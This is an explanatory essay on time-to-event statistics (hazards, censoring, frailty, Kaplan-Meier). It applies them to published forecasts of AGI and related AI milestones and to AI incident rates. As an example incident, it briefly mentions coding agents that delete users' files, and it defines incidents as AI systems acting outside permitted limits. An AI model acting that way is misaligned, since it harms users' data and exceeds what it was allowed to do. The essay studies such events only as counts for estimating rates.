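# Time-to-event models for forecasting AI milestones and AI incident rates

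## Hazards, survival curves and censoring

Time-to-event models, which statisticians also call survival analysis, estimate how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient dying, a borrower defaulting or a machine breaking. Their central quantity is the hazard, the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet.

*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces time-to-event methods to a table of London deaths that John Graunt published in 1662. The records gave no ages at death, so Graunt largely guessed them from the causes. In 1693 Edmond Halley used a table from what is now Wrocław to calculate the probability of dying within the next year, and priced annuities (contracts that pay an income for life) from the result. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook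 from the US standards institute NIST, maritime and life insurers were setting their rates with such tools by the nineteenth century. Life insurers still price policies this way, and lenders estimate when borrowers will default to set interest rates and reserves.

The question of when an AI system will first reach a milestone (a defined capability or achievement) has the same form as the question of how often AI incidents occur. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside its permitted limits.

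### Hazard, survival and cumulative hazard

Write T for the time at which the event happens. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is later than t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t) is a rate: take the chance that the event happens between t and t + Δ, given that it has not happened by t, and divide by Δ, for a very small Δ. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard added up from time 0 to time t, or the area under the hazard curve. Three formulas link them:

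- H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du
- S(t) = e^(−H(t))
- h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), where S′ is the slope of the survival curve

The second formula is the one worth remembering, and it can be derived by dividing the time up to t into many short steps of length Δ. The chance of getting through one step without the event is 1 − hΔ, which is almost exactly e^(−hΔ) when Δ is small. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product of these chances. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the product is e raised to minus the sum of the hΔ terms, and that sum is the cumulative hazard.

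Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.05 per year. The cumulative hazard is then H(t) = 0.05t, and the probability that the event has not happened by time t is S(t) = e^(−0.05t). This probability is 95.1% after one year, 60.7% after ten and 36.8% after twenty. The median wait, or half-life, is the time at which S(t) reaches one half, which is ln 2 / 0.05, or about 13.9 years. The mean wait is longer, 1 / 0.05 = 20 years, because a few very long waits pull it up. Two forecasters who agree on the hazard can therefore give dates about six years apart if one reports the median and the other the mean.

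Under a constant hazard, the event is less likely to happen in a later year than in an earlier one, because it can happen in a given year only if it has not happened already. The probability is 4.9% for the first year and 3.0% for the eleventh.

The same formulas apply when the hazard changes over time. If it is 2% in the first year, then 4%, 6% and 8% in the next three, the cumulative hazard after four years is 0.20 and survival is e^(−0.20), or 82%. The survival curve crosses one half when the cumulative hazard reaches 0.693, however the hazard varies.

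A yearly hazard differs slightly from the probability of an event within a year. A hazard of 0.05 per year gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.05) = 4.9% over a full year, because the hazard applies only while the event has not yet happened, and the probability of that falls as the year goes on. If instead the probability over each whole year is exactly 5%, survival after n years is 0.95ⁿ and the half-life is 13.5 years. The difference between hazard and probability is trivial at 5% but large for fast events. For example, a hazard of 2 per year means an 86% chance within the year. As Chen points out, a continuous hazard can exceed 1, but a hazard defined over whole periods cannot, because it is a probability.

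### Common shapes, and what each implies about waiting

A few standard formulas cover most hazard shapes seen in practice. The table shows how much they differ before and after a shared median of 13.9 years. The last column gives the median further wait for a case that has reached 13.9 years without the event.

| Distribution | S(t) | Hazard at 1 year | At 5 years | At 13.9 years | At 40 years | Further wait |
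|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−λt) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 13.9 years |
| Weibull, p = 2 | e^(−(λt)^p) | 0.7% | 3.6% | 10.0% | 28.9% | 5.7 years |
| Weibull, p = 0.5 | e^(−(λt)^p) | 9.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 41.6 years |
| Log-logistic, β = 2 | 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β) | 1.0% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 10.1 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ) | 1.3% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 13.4 years |

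Here λ sets the time scale, m is the median, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

The exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution with a constant hazard. Under it, the chance of the event occurring in the next year is the same after fourteen years without the event as it was on the first day. The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter p, with hazard h(t) = λp(λt)^(p−1). The hazard rises over time when p is above 1, falls when p is below 1, and is constant when p equals 1, which gives the exponential distribution (Rocke, 2021, *Parametric Survival Models*). As time passes without the event, the expected remaining wait gets shorter if the hazard is rising and longer if it is falling.

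Under the lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. According to the statistical software company JMP, the hazard starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls back towards zero. The log-logistic hazard, (β/m)(t/m)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/m)^β), behaves much the same way when β is above 1, but only falls when β is at or below 1. The lognormal, or the log-logistic with β above 1, suits an event that is unlikely at first, has a period when it is most likely, and becomes steadily less likely if that period passes without it.

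Sometimes the mechanism behind an event favors one of these formulas. The Weibull arises when something fails as soon as the first of its many weak points gives way, and the lognormal when damage builds up in many small steps, each proportional to the damage already present. But NIST warns that in small samples it is often hard to tell the two apart by how well they fit. This matters for AI milestones, where samples are small and the forecasts of interest extend beyond the data. In the table, the Weibull with p = 2 and the log-logistic are within half a percentage point of each other at one year but differ more than sixfold at forty. A cautious alternative is to give each year its own constant hazard, which approximates any curve and makes the assumptions about later years visible.

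### Cases that have not finished, and cases that are missing

Waiting-time data nearly always include cases in which the event has not happened yet. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning they know only that the wait is longer than the time observed so far. For example, a benchmark task that no AI system has solved by the end of 2026 is a censored case.

Dropping cases in which the event has not yet happened can greatly overstate the hazard. In a hypothetical set of five mathematics problems, AI systems solved three after 2, 4 and 6 years, and the other two remain open after 10 and 18 years. Using only the solved problems gives three events in 12 years of waiting, a hazard of 25% a year. Including the open ones gives three events in 40 years, or 7.5% a year.

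The second figure is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the hazard that makes the observed data most probable. A problem solved at time t contributes h(t)S(t) to the likelihood, the probability density of an event at that time, and a problem still open at time t contributes S(t), the probability of lasting at least that long. With a constant hazard h, the product of the five contributions is h³e^(−40h), which is largest at h = 3/40. For any data set, the constant-hazard estimate is the number of events divided by the total time observed, including time from censored cases.

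Those censored years do little to reduce the relative error of such an estimate, which shrinks with the square root of the number of events, whatever the number of cases. With three events, the standard error is about 58% of the estimate. In an example from NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail.

The method also assumes that censoring is independent of the event, meaning that censored cases have neither a higher nor a lower risk of future events than the rest (*MENSA*, 2024). The assumption fails if, for example, a benchmark's maintainers stop testing because the best systems are close to solving it. The censored cases are then the ones nearest to the event, so the estimated hazard is too low. An outcome that makes the event impossible, such as a permanent ban on the relevant research, is a competing event and requires a different model.

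In left-truncated data, cases that ended before observation began, or that nobody ever noticed, are missing entirely. For example, a list of open mathematics problems compiled today omits every problem already solved, so problems seem to take longer to solve than they do.

If the date of entry is known, the standard correction is to count each case only from the moment observers began to follow it. Rodríguez (2018) explains this method in *Survival Analysis*, where he calls the situation delayed entry. A problem posed in 1980, added to a list in 2010 and solved in 2020 contributes one event and ten years of waiting. Counting all forty years would wrongly include the thirty before it was listed, when a solution would have kept it off the list. The correction can't account for unreported incidents, which leave no entry date or other record. Only outside evidence about how many incidents go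 unreported can help with those.

### Clocks and exposure

Time-to-event models can measure the wait for an event on a scale other than time. Chen mentions a study that used survival methods to decide how many newspapers to stock, with copies sold in place of days. The chosen scale is the model's clock, and for an AI milestone it could be calendar years, researcher-years, attempts, or the computing power developers have used for training.

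The choice of clock can change the shape of the hazard. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.00001 per researcher-year spent on a problem. If the number of people working on it grows from 2,000 to 10,000, the hazard per calendar year rises from 2% to 10%. Which clock is better is an empirical question. A forecaster who thinks that effort drives discovery should prefer researcher-years, but also has to forecast the number of researchers.

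The clock also needs a starting point, which for a hospital patient might be admission. For an AI milestone, it could be the year someone first proposed the milestone, the first serious attempt, or the founding of the field in the 1950s. The choice doesn't affect the forecast from today onward if the hazard is constant. But in a Weibull model with p = 2, the hazard is proportional to the time since the start, so moving the start from twenty years ago to ten years ago halves today's hazard for a given λ.

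For incidents, the matching idea is exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. Two coding agents that have each deleted a user's files three times have very different incident rates if one has run a thousand tasks and the other ten million.

NIST gives an example that measures time in hours of use. A car fuel pump has a Weibull lifetime with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours, and a typical driver runs it for 800 hours a year. Five years of driving is 4,000 hours, so the chance of failure by then is 1 − e^(−(4,000/8,000)^1.5), or about 30%. A taxi that runs the same pump for 4,000 hours a year would reach the same chance of failure in one year.

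### Events that happen once and events that recur

A milestone, such as the first proof of a given theorem by an AI system, happens only once, but the same system can cause more than one incident. NIST uses different terms for the two cases. It restricts "hazard" to first failures, and for systems that are repaired and returned to service it uses a rate of occurrence, the expected number of failures per unit of time.

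The basic model for recurring events is the Poisson process. It assumes that incidents arrive at some rate λ per unit of exposure and that incidents in one stretch of exposure do not affect incidents in another. Over an amount of exposure E, the expected number of incidents is μ = λE, and the probability of exactly k incidents is μᵏe^(−μ) / k!. At a rate of two incidents per million tasks, a deployment of 500,000 tasks has μ = 1. The chances of no incident and of exactly one are each 36.8%, and the chance of two or more is 26.4%, so a clean record over the deployment would be weak evidence that the rate is lower than two per million.

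The probability of no incident during exposure E, e^(−λE), is the exponential survival function with exposure in place of time. So in a Poisson process with constant rate λ, the wait for the first incident and the wait from each incident to the next all have constant hazard λ.

If the rate changes, μ is the integral of the rate over the exposure, just as the cumulative hazard is the integral of the hazard. Reliability engineers often let the expected count grow as a power of exposure, proportional to E^b. A value of b below 1 describes a system that its makers are improving as they find faults. With b = 0.5, quadrupling the exposure doubles the expected number of incidents. The independence assumption is harder to relax. One software flaw can cause many incidents in the same week, and a Poisson model fitted to such clusters will understate how much the count varies between periods.

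### Why a mixed group seems to grow safer

The calculations so far treat all cases as alike, but real cases differ, often in ways nobody has measured. Measured differences, or covariates, can go into the model directly. Unmeasured differences in hazard are called frailty, and their effect regularly misleads people.

Suppose that half of 1,000 cases have a 20% chance of the event each year and the other half have a 2% chance. Each case's chance stays the same from year to year.

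| Years elapsed | High-hazard cases left | Low-hazard cases left | Average chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% |
| 1 | 400 | 490 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 256 | 471 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 164 | 452 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 54 | 409 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 6 | 334 | 2.3% |

The average falls by more than a third in five years because the high-hazard cases drop out first. (Continuous hazards of 0.20 and 0.02 give an average of 7.2% at year five.) *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the general rule. If π(t) is the high-hazard share of the cases still left at time t, and h₁(t) and h₂(t) are the hazards of the high-hazard and low-hazard groups, the overall hazard is π(t)h₁(t) + (1 − π(t))h₂(t). Over time it approaches the hazard of the low-hazard group. One of the paper's examples is released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each prisoner's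 hazard may be constant, and the rate may fall because the "incorrigible" return to prison early, so that those still free are increasingly the reformed. Another example is oil exploration, where each new discovery takes more drilling than the last. This can happen without geologists getting worse, because the big and easy fields tend to be found first.

The same effect could appear in AI data. If operators withdraw incident-prone AI systems early, the incident rate among those still in use falls even though no developer has fixed anything. Similarly, AI may solve a set of research problems quickly at first and then slowly because only the harder ones remain, even if the systems working on them are as good as before or better.

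Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, illustrate the effect with a population split evenly between constant hazards of 0.5 and 0.1 per unit of time. The group hazard starts at 0.3 and falls to about 0.15 by time 5, because only 12% of the survivors then belong to the high-hazard half. They say they chose these numbers to make the effect visible, and that it shrinks when events are rare. Dividing both hazards in the table above by a hundred shows the same shrinkage. The average hazard starts at 0.110% and is still just under 0.110% after five years, because almost every case of either kind remains.

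In an extreme form of the mixture, part of the group can never have the event. The group's hazard then falls towards zero, and its survival curve levels off above zero. Demographers use such a model for first marriage. Rodríguez reproduces a fit to 1976 data from Colombia in which 85.8% of people eventually marry and the other 14.2% never do.

A falling hazard may reflect a real change in individual cases or only a change in the mix of cases still at risk, which results from frailty (unobserved differences in risk between cases). Lindqvist (2021) states in *Heterogeneity* that data with one event per case cannot identify the effect of frailty unless we assume a particular form for the individual hazard. Recurring events help because, when an AI system keeps running after each incident, we can gradually estimate its own incident rate.

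The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who is unsure about a single case. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of an event is equally likely to be 20% or 2% should forecast 11% for the first year. After five years without the event, the 20% rate has a probability of 27% and the 2% rate has a probability of 73%, so the forecast should be 6.8%. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard falls even though the true hazard is constant.

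### What insurers and lenders have that AI forecasters usually lack

A life insurer with 100,000 policyholders of about the same age, each with a 1% chance of dying within the year, can expect about 1,000 deaths. By the square-root rule, that is enough to estimate the death rate to within about 3%. The insurer also knows the exposure, because it records how long each policy was in force. The shape of the curve is familiar too. *Parametric Survival Distributions* notes that actuaries make extensive use of the Gompertz distribution, whose hazard λe^(θt) grows exponentially with age, and according to Rodríguez it fits adult mortality in developed countries remarkably well. A lender with many similar loans and a monthly record of who has paid is in much the same position.

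A forecaster of an AI milestone usually has only one case, and it is censored because the milestone hasn't happened yet. Past milestones can serve as comparison cases, but they differ from one another far more than people of the same age in a mortality table, and the forecast depends heavily on which ones are chosen. AI incidents may be numerous enough to estimate a rate, but public records seldom include the exposure needed to calculate it.

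Insurers can also assume stationarity, meaning that the process behind past events will keep producing events in the same way, because sixty-year-olds die at nearly the same rate this year as last year. AI developers, however, replace their systems every few months. If a system averages one serious incident per ten million tasks and its developer retires it after five million, its record will most likely show no serious incidents.

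## Restating published AI forecasts as yearly hazards

Most published forecasts of AI milestones give a single date or a few points on a probability distribution, such as 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2035, and few give hazards. The formulas linking hazard and survival convert either form into yearly hazards, though a single date also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### What each form can express

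A forecast given as a single date leaves out how sure the forecaster is, and often also whether the date is the most likely year, the median or the mean. *AI 2027*, for example, is a scenario in which AI systems come to outperform the best humans at every cognitive task. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that nearly everyone on the team thought 2027 was close to the most likely year. Lifland added that 2027 was also roughly the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing, but that Kokotajlo's median was later by the time they published.

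Lifland also described a problem with always choosing the likeliest outcome. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, so a story built from the likeliest outcome for each month never includes it. Yet the chance of it happening within three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%.

A probability distribution avoids both problems, and it can leave some probability for the event never happening. After a year without the event, the forecaster removes the probability assigned to that year and scales up the rest. If the forecast was 10% for the first year and 50% by the end of the tenth, the chance of the event by the end of the tenth year is now (50 − 10) / 90, or 44%. People can be misled if they keep quoting the original figures after part of the period has passed.

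A hazard curve needs no rescaling after a year passes without the event. The forecaster drops that year and keeps the remaining hazards, which already account for what could be learned from the event not happening. Only other news, such as a surprising test result, is a reason to redraw them. Small yearly hazards look negligible, but 3% a year gives about a 50% chance of the event within 23 years. Some readers make the opposite mistake and add the hazards up. Over 33 years at 3%, that gives 99%, but the correct probability is about 63%, because each year's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened.

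A forecast that gives a single date is wrong if the date passes without the event, whatever spread the forecaster had in mind. But a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and a median of 22 years gives a 50% chance that the event will not have happened after 22 years.

### Converting the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when more than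 half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A median forecast of 2050 is 24 years from 2026. If the hazard is constant, it is ln 2 / 24, or about 2.9% a year. The superforecasters' median of 21 years gives about 3.3% a year.

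A lognormal curve with the same median has a hazard that rises and then falls. With its spread σ set to 0.8, its quartiles are 14 and 41 years, close to the experts' 13 and 39. The constant-hazard curve fits worse, with quartiles of 10 and 48 years. The lognormal curve's yearly hazard is 0.02% after one year, 1.5% after five and 3.2% after ten. It peaks at about 4.2% around 2050 and falls to 3.9% by 2066.

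The choice of curve also determines how much the forecast should change as time passes without AGI. Suppose five years pass with no AGI and no other relevant news. The median becomes five years later under the constant hazard, moving from 2050 to 2055, but only about seven months later under the lognormal, because the total chance of AGI in those five years was only 2.5% under that curve.

A single date is also an ambiguous summary of the lognormal. The distribution's most likely year is about 2039, its median is 2050 and its mean is about 2059, and a forecaster could honestly report any of them as "the" date.

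### What "this century" does to the forecast

All of these conversions assume that AGI arrives before 2100. A constant hazard of 2.9% cannot fully respect that assumption, since it leaves a 12% chance of still waiting in 2100. To drop the assumption, multiply each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8. This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. The median is then in the late 2050s. (The result is approximate, because each figure is a median across panelists and may not match any one person's forecast.)

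The average yearly hazard between two dates is ln(S₁/S₂)/n, where S₁ and S₂ are the survival probabilities at the earlier and later dates and n is the number of years between them.

| Period | Assuming arrival before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2039 | 2.2% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 2039 to 2050 | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 2065 to 2100 | Rises without limit | 2.0% |

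The middle column assumes that the event is certain to happen before 2100, so the hazard has to grow without limit as that year approaches. Panelists need not believe this about AI. Without the assumption, the hazard is fairly flat. A constant hazard of 2.1% a year, which matches the 40% chance by 2050, gives about 79% before 2100, close to the panel's 80%.

The remaining 20% includes the probability that the event happens after 2100, so it is only an upper limit on the never-fraction, the probability that the event never happens. A model with a never-fraction π has the survival function S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t), where S₀ is the survival curve for the cases in which the event eventually happens. Its cumulative hazard can never exceed −ln π, which is 1.61 if π is 20%. Two forecasters could agree on every probability up to 2100 and still disagree about what comes after. One might set π to 20%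 and expect the event by 2100 in all other cases, while the other might set π to zero and expect a hazard of about 2% a year to continue indefinitely.

Each year that passes without AGI makes it more likely that AGI will arrive late or never. On the experts' figures, the chance of no AGI before 2100 would rise from 20% today to 33% if AGI had not arrived by 2050, and to 50% if it had not arrived by 2065.

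### A quick test of shape

Two percentiles from the same forecast give a rough check on whether its hazard rises or falls. Under a constant hazard, the cumulative hazard reaches ln 2 (0.693) at the median and ln 10 (2.303) at the 90th percentile, so the 90th-percentile wait is 3.32 times the median wait, whatever the rate.

For a Weibull distribution with shape p, the ratio is 3.32^(1/p), so p = 1.20 / ln(ratio). The hazard falls over time if the ratio is above 3.32 and rises if it is below. The waits must run from the date of the forecast, because dividing one calendar year by another gives a meaningless ratio.

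Epoch AI, a research group, collected percentiles from older forecasts of AGI or similarly transformative AI. The table below applies the test to three of those forecasts and to two from December 2025 for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI system that could replace all the coders at a company developing AGI. The December figures come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a simulation of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

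| Forecast | Median wait | 90th-percentile wait | Ratio | Weibull p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 37 years | 126 years | 3.4 | 0.98 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 18 years | 55 years | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Metaculus forecasting site, 2022 | 17 years | 171 years | 10.1 | 0.52 |
| AI Futures simulation, Lifland's settings | 5 years | 36 years | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Lifland's own view | 6.5 years | 59 years | 9.1 | 0.54 |

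Epoch AI filled some gaps in its collection of forecasts by fitting a gamma distribution, so a ratio calculated from the collection can partly reflect the choice of that distribution.

The last two rows show why the percentiles must come from the same forecast. The simulation, run with Lifland's settings, put the median in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062. Lifland then moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of training data. Combining Lifland's median with the simulation's 90th percentile would give a ratio of about 5.5, which matches neither forecast.

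The test also covers only the later half of the curve. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, 1.5 years away, so the median wait was 4.3 times the 10th-percentile wait. Under a constant hazard it would be 6.6 times, so the early hazard was rising. Lifland's forecast implies an average hazard of about 7% a year until mid-2027, 12% a year from then until mid-2032, and 3% a year from then until 2085, a rise and fall that no single Weibull curve can reproduce.

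This rise and fall makes sense if the forecaster thinks current trends will probably lead to the milestone soon but recognizes that they may be overlooking a serious obstacle. If the milestone has not arrived by the mid-2030s, the obstacle is probably real, and the remaining wait could be long.

### The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete had grown faster than expected.

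In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The team was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, a team member, published the updated model's probabilities, which were 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these were too confident and also published lower personal estimates of 60% and 80%.

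Neither pair includes a median, but the shape test works with any two probabilities. Each probability P converts to a cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − P), and the shape is p = ln(H₂/H₁) / ln(t₂/t₁). Counted from August 2026, t₁ and t₂ are about 3.4 and 8.4 years. The model's figures give p = 0.7, with an average hazard of 36% a year up to 2030 and 22% a year over the next five years. Halstead's own figures give p = 0.6, with hazards of 27% and 14%. Halstead's adjustment therefore did more than delay the date, because it cut the later hazard by a larger proportion than the earlier one. A forecaster who suspects that the model is missing an obstacle should adjust it in this way.

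Much larger changes came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had implied less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup this large by November.

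The team now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes all human AI researchers obsolete, would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, in August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. If the hazard is constant, the August forecast implies a hazard of about 29% a year, and any chance above 50% by the end of 2027 implies at least 61% a year.

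The AI Futures forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That corresponds to a constant hazard of 38% to 92% a year, at least 13 times the 2.9% from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts for a broadly similar milestone. The comparison is rough because the experts answered about six months earlier and their 2.9% assumes arrival this century, whereas the AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

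Even so, the disagreement would not be settled if the event did not happen in 2027. Someone who initially gave equal weight to a 50% chance by January 2028 and a constant yearly hazard of 2.9% should then still give the first view a weight of about 34%.

Other forecasters thought the team had moved too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to general expertise. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but a system that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields before it could match experts in all of them. This implies two separate hazards, one for reaching the superhuman researcher and one for getting from there to general expertise, and METR's estimate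 bears only on the first. The distinction seems right, and it is easy to miss when a forecast gives a single distribution for the final date.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys ask thousands of researchers about milestones like these. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the results of the newest one they knew of. Katja Grace and co-authors ran that survey in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. The median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median for full automation of labor was 2116, compared with 2164 in the earlier survey.

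Counted from 2023, 2047 is 24 years away, which again gives a constant hazard of 2.9% a year. The year 2116 gives about 0.75%. A researcher who thinks machines will do every task better than humans would presumably think they could also do every job, so the fourfold gap between the hazards is hard to explain by the definitions alone.

The surveyors ask some respondents for the probability that a milestone will happen within fixed numbers of years, and others for the years in which its probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, average the fitted curves across people, and take the median of the averaged curve.

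Averaging the respondents' forecasts can produce a combined hazard that stays flat or falls even if every respondent expects it to rise, as in any group with mixed hazards. For example, Epoch AI lists the 2022 survey's percentiles as 2029, 2059 and 2148, and a constant hazard of 1.9% a year comes close to all three.

Sarma and colleagues report that question framing can shift estimates for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. Respondents asked for the probability of a milestone by fixed years have tended to give later dates than those asked to name a year. Adding 10 to 15 years to a 24-year median lowers the constant yearly hazard from 2.9% to between 1.8% and 2.0%.

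Someone with a settled distribution in mind would answer both kinds of question consistently, so the shift suggests that many respondents do not have one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats the effect as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI. Asking directly for yearly hazards might well produce a third set of answers.

### Why forecast dates move

Most older predictions are single dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three compared computer speed with estimates of the brain's processing power. The AI Futures team thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, particularly compared with what most people at the time would probably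 have predicted.

If each date is treated as a median under a constant hazard, Moravec's first date implies a hazard of 3.2% a year, and his revised date implies 1.7%. Eleven years without the milestone would alone have made the first date 11 years later, moving it to 2021. The other 19 years of the change must have another cause, such as a new view of how much computing power the task required.

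A forecaster who assigns AGI a constant hazard of 3.5% a year should say every year, until it arrives, that it is twenty years away, though people often mock forecasters for doing this. This is consistent with the principle that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction of the next update, because that principle holds only on average across all possible outcomes, including the event itself. Under a constant hazard of 2.9% a year, the forecaster will most likely push the expected date back by a year each year. This is balanced by the small chance that the event arrives that year, about 35 years ahead of the expected date.

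Waiting without the event happening cannot make a forecast date earlier, so forecasters who move their dates earlier must have learned something else about the pace of progress. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracked a set of public forecasters, who mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating it most. That gives some reason to treat the panel's 2.9% as too low for the near term, but these were forecasts of intermediate progress, which can be fast without bringing the final milestone equally close.

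### Does the conversion add anything?

A distribution and a hazard curve for the same event contain the same information, because each determines the other through S(t) = e^(−H(t)). Rewriting a forecaster's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 as 2.9% a year therefore adds no evidence and cannot make the forecast more accurate.

The objection is correct and applies to every conversion above. But hazards make some kinds of reasoning much easier. The simplest example is updating after a year without the event. The distribution gives the same answer, but only if someone remembers to rescale it.

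The larger gain comes from letting the hazard depend on covariates such as computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) does this for the risk of an AI catastrophe. One part of its hazard depends on how capable the most advanced AI is, and another depends on how fast capability is growing. Safety research reduces both. A pause in development removes the second part immediately, while the first continues and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by 0.36. A distribution of catastrophe dates, by contrast, would have to be redrawn from scratch for each possible pause.

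Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend forecasts conditional on different policies, and a hazard model with covariates is one way to build them.

Hazards also make it easier to include competing events. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so they estimate when a milestone would arrive if nobody intervened. To estimate when it will arrive given that someone might intervene, a forecaster needs a second hazard for the intervention, which is added to the first for as long as neither event has happened. Hazard models can also easily include censored cases, such as problems that are still unsolved.

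A time-to-event model does not supply the hazard itself, so its extra structure helps only if a forecaster has data or sound arguments about how the hazard responds to computing power, policy or other factors. Three published percentiles determine only the average hazard over three periods. A forecaster who turns them into a separate figure for each of the next thirty years is assuming how the hazard varies from year to year.

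## Learning from how long past problems stayed open

A forecaster who has no hazard estimate for a milestone can derive one from a reference class, a set of earlier problems that resemble it. The best-documented reference class for AI comes from mathematics, because mathematicians state their conjectures (unproved claims) precisely and usually agree on when someone has settled them. Events in mathematics in 2026 also showed that a long record can be badly misleading.

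### Choosing the problems

Compiling the list of problems takes most of the judgment. Each problem needs a start date and either a solution date or the last date on which someone confirmed it was still open. Whoever compiles the list also has to decide whose solutions count. The data below record the time until anyone, human or machine, solves a problem, not the time until an AI system first solves it.

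Counting solved problems also requires a rule for partial solutions. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a study of whether the pace of discovery has changed in several fields, includes the case of an OpenAI model that settled half of Problem 100 on a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green. The other half remains open, so this could reasonably count as one solution or none.

The safest list of problems is one compiled years ago, before anyone knew which would be solved. Green's list, for example, has circulated since 2018. A list written today from memory will over-represent problems that became famous, often because of how they were resolved.

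### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates a survival curve from such a list without assuming a shape for the hazard. In a hypothetical list of seven problems, mathematicians solved four, after 2, 5, 9 and 15 years, and the other three are still open after 6, 12 and 20 years.

For each time to solution, we count the problems that had stayed open that long and were still under observation, then multiply the curve by the share of them that stayed open longer.

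| Years since posed | Problems under observation | Event | Share getting past | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | Solved | 6/7 | 85.7% |
| 5 | 6 | Solved | 5/6 | 71.4% |
| 6 | 5 | Open, record ends | 1 | 71.4% |
| 9 | 4 | Solved | 3/4 | 53.6% |
| 12 | 3 | Open, record ends | 1 | 53.6% |
| 15 | 2 | Solved | 1/2 | 26.8% |
| 20 | 1 | Open, record ends | 1 | 26.8% |

In symbols, S(t) is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all solution times tᵢ up to t, where dᵢ is the number of problems solved at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number under observation just before tᵢ. A problem that is still open counts in nᵢ until its record ends, and its removal does not lower the curve.

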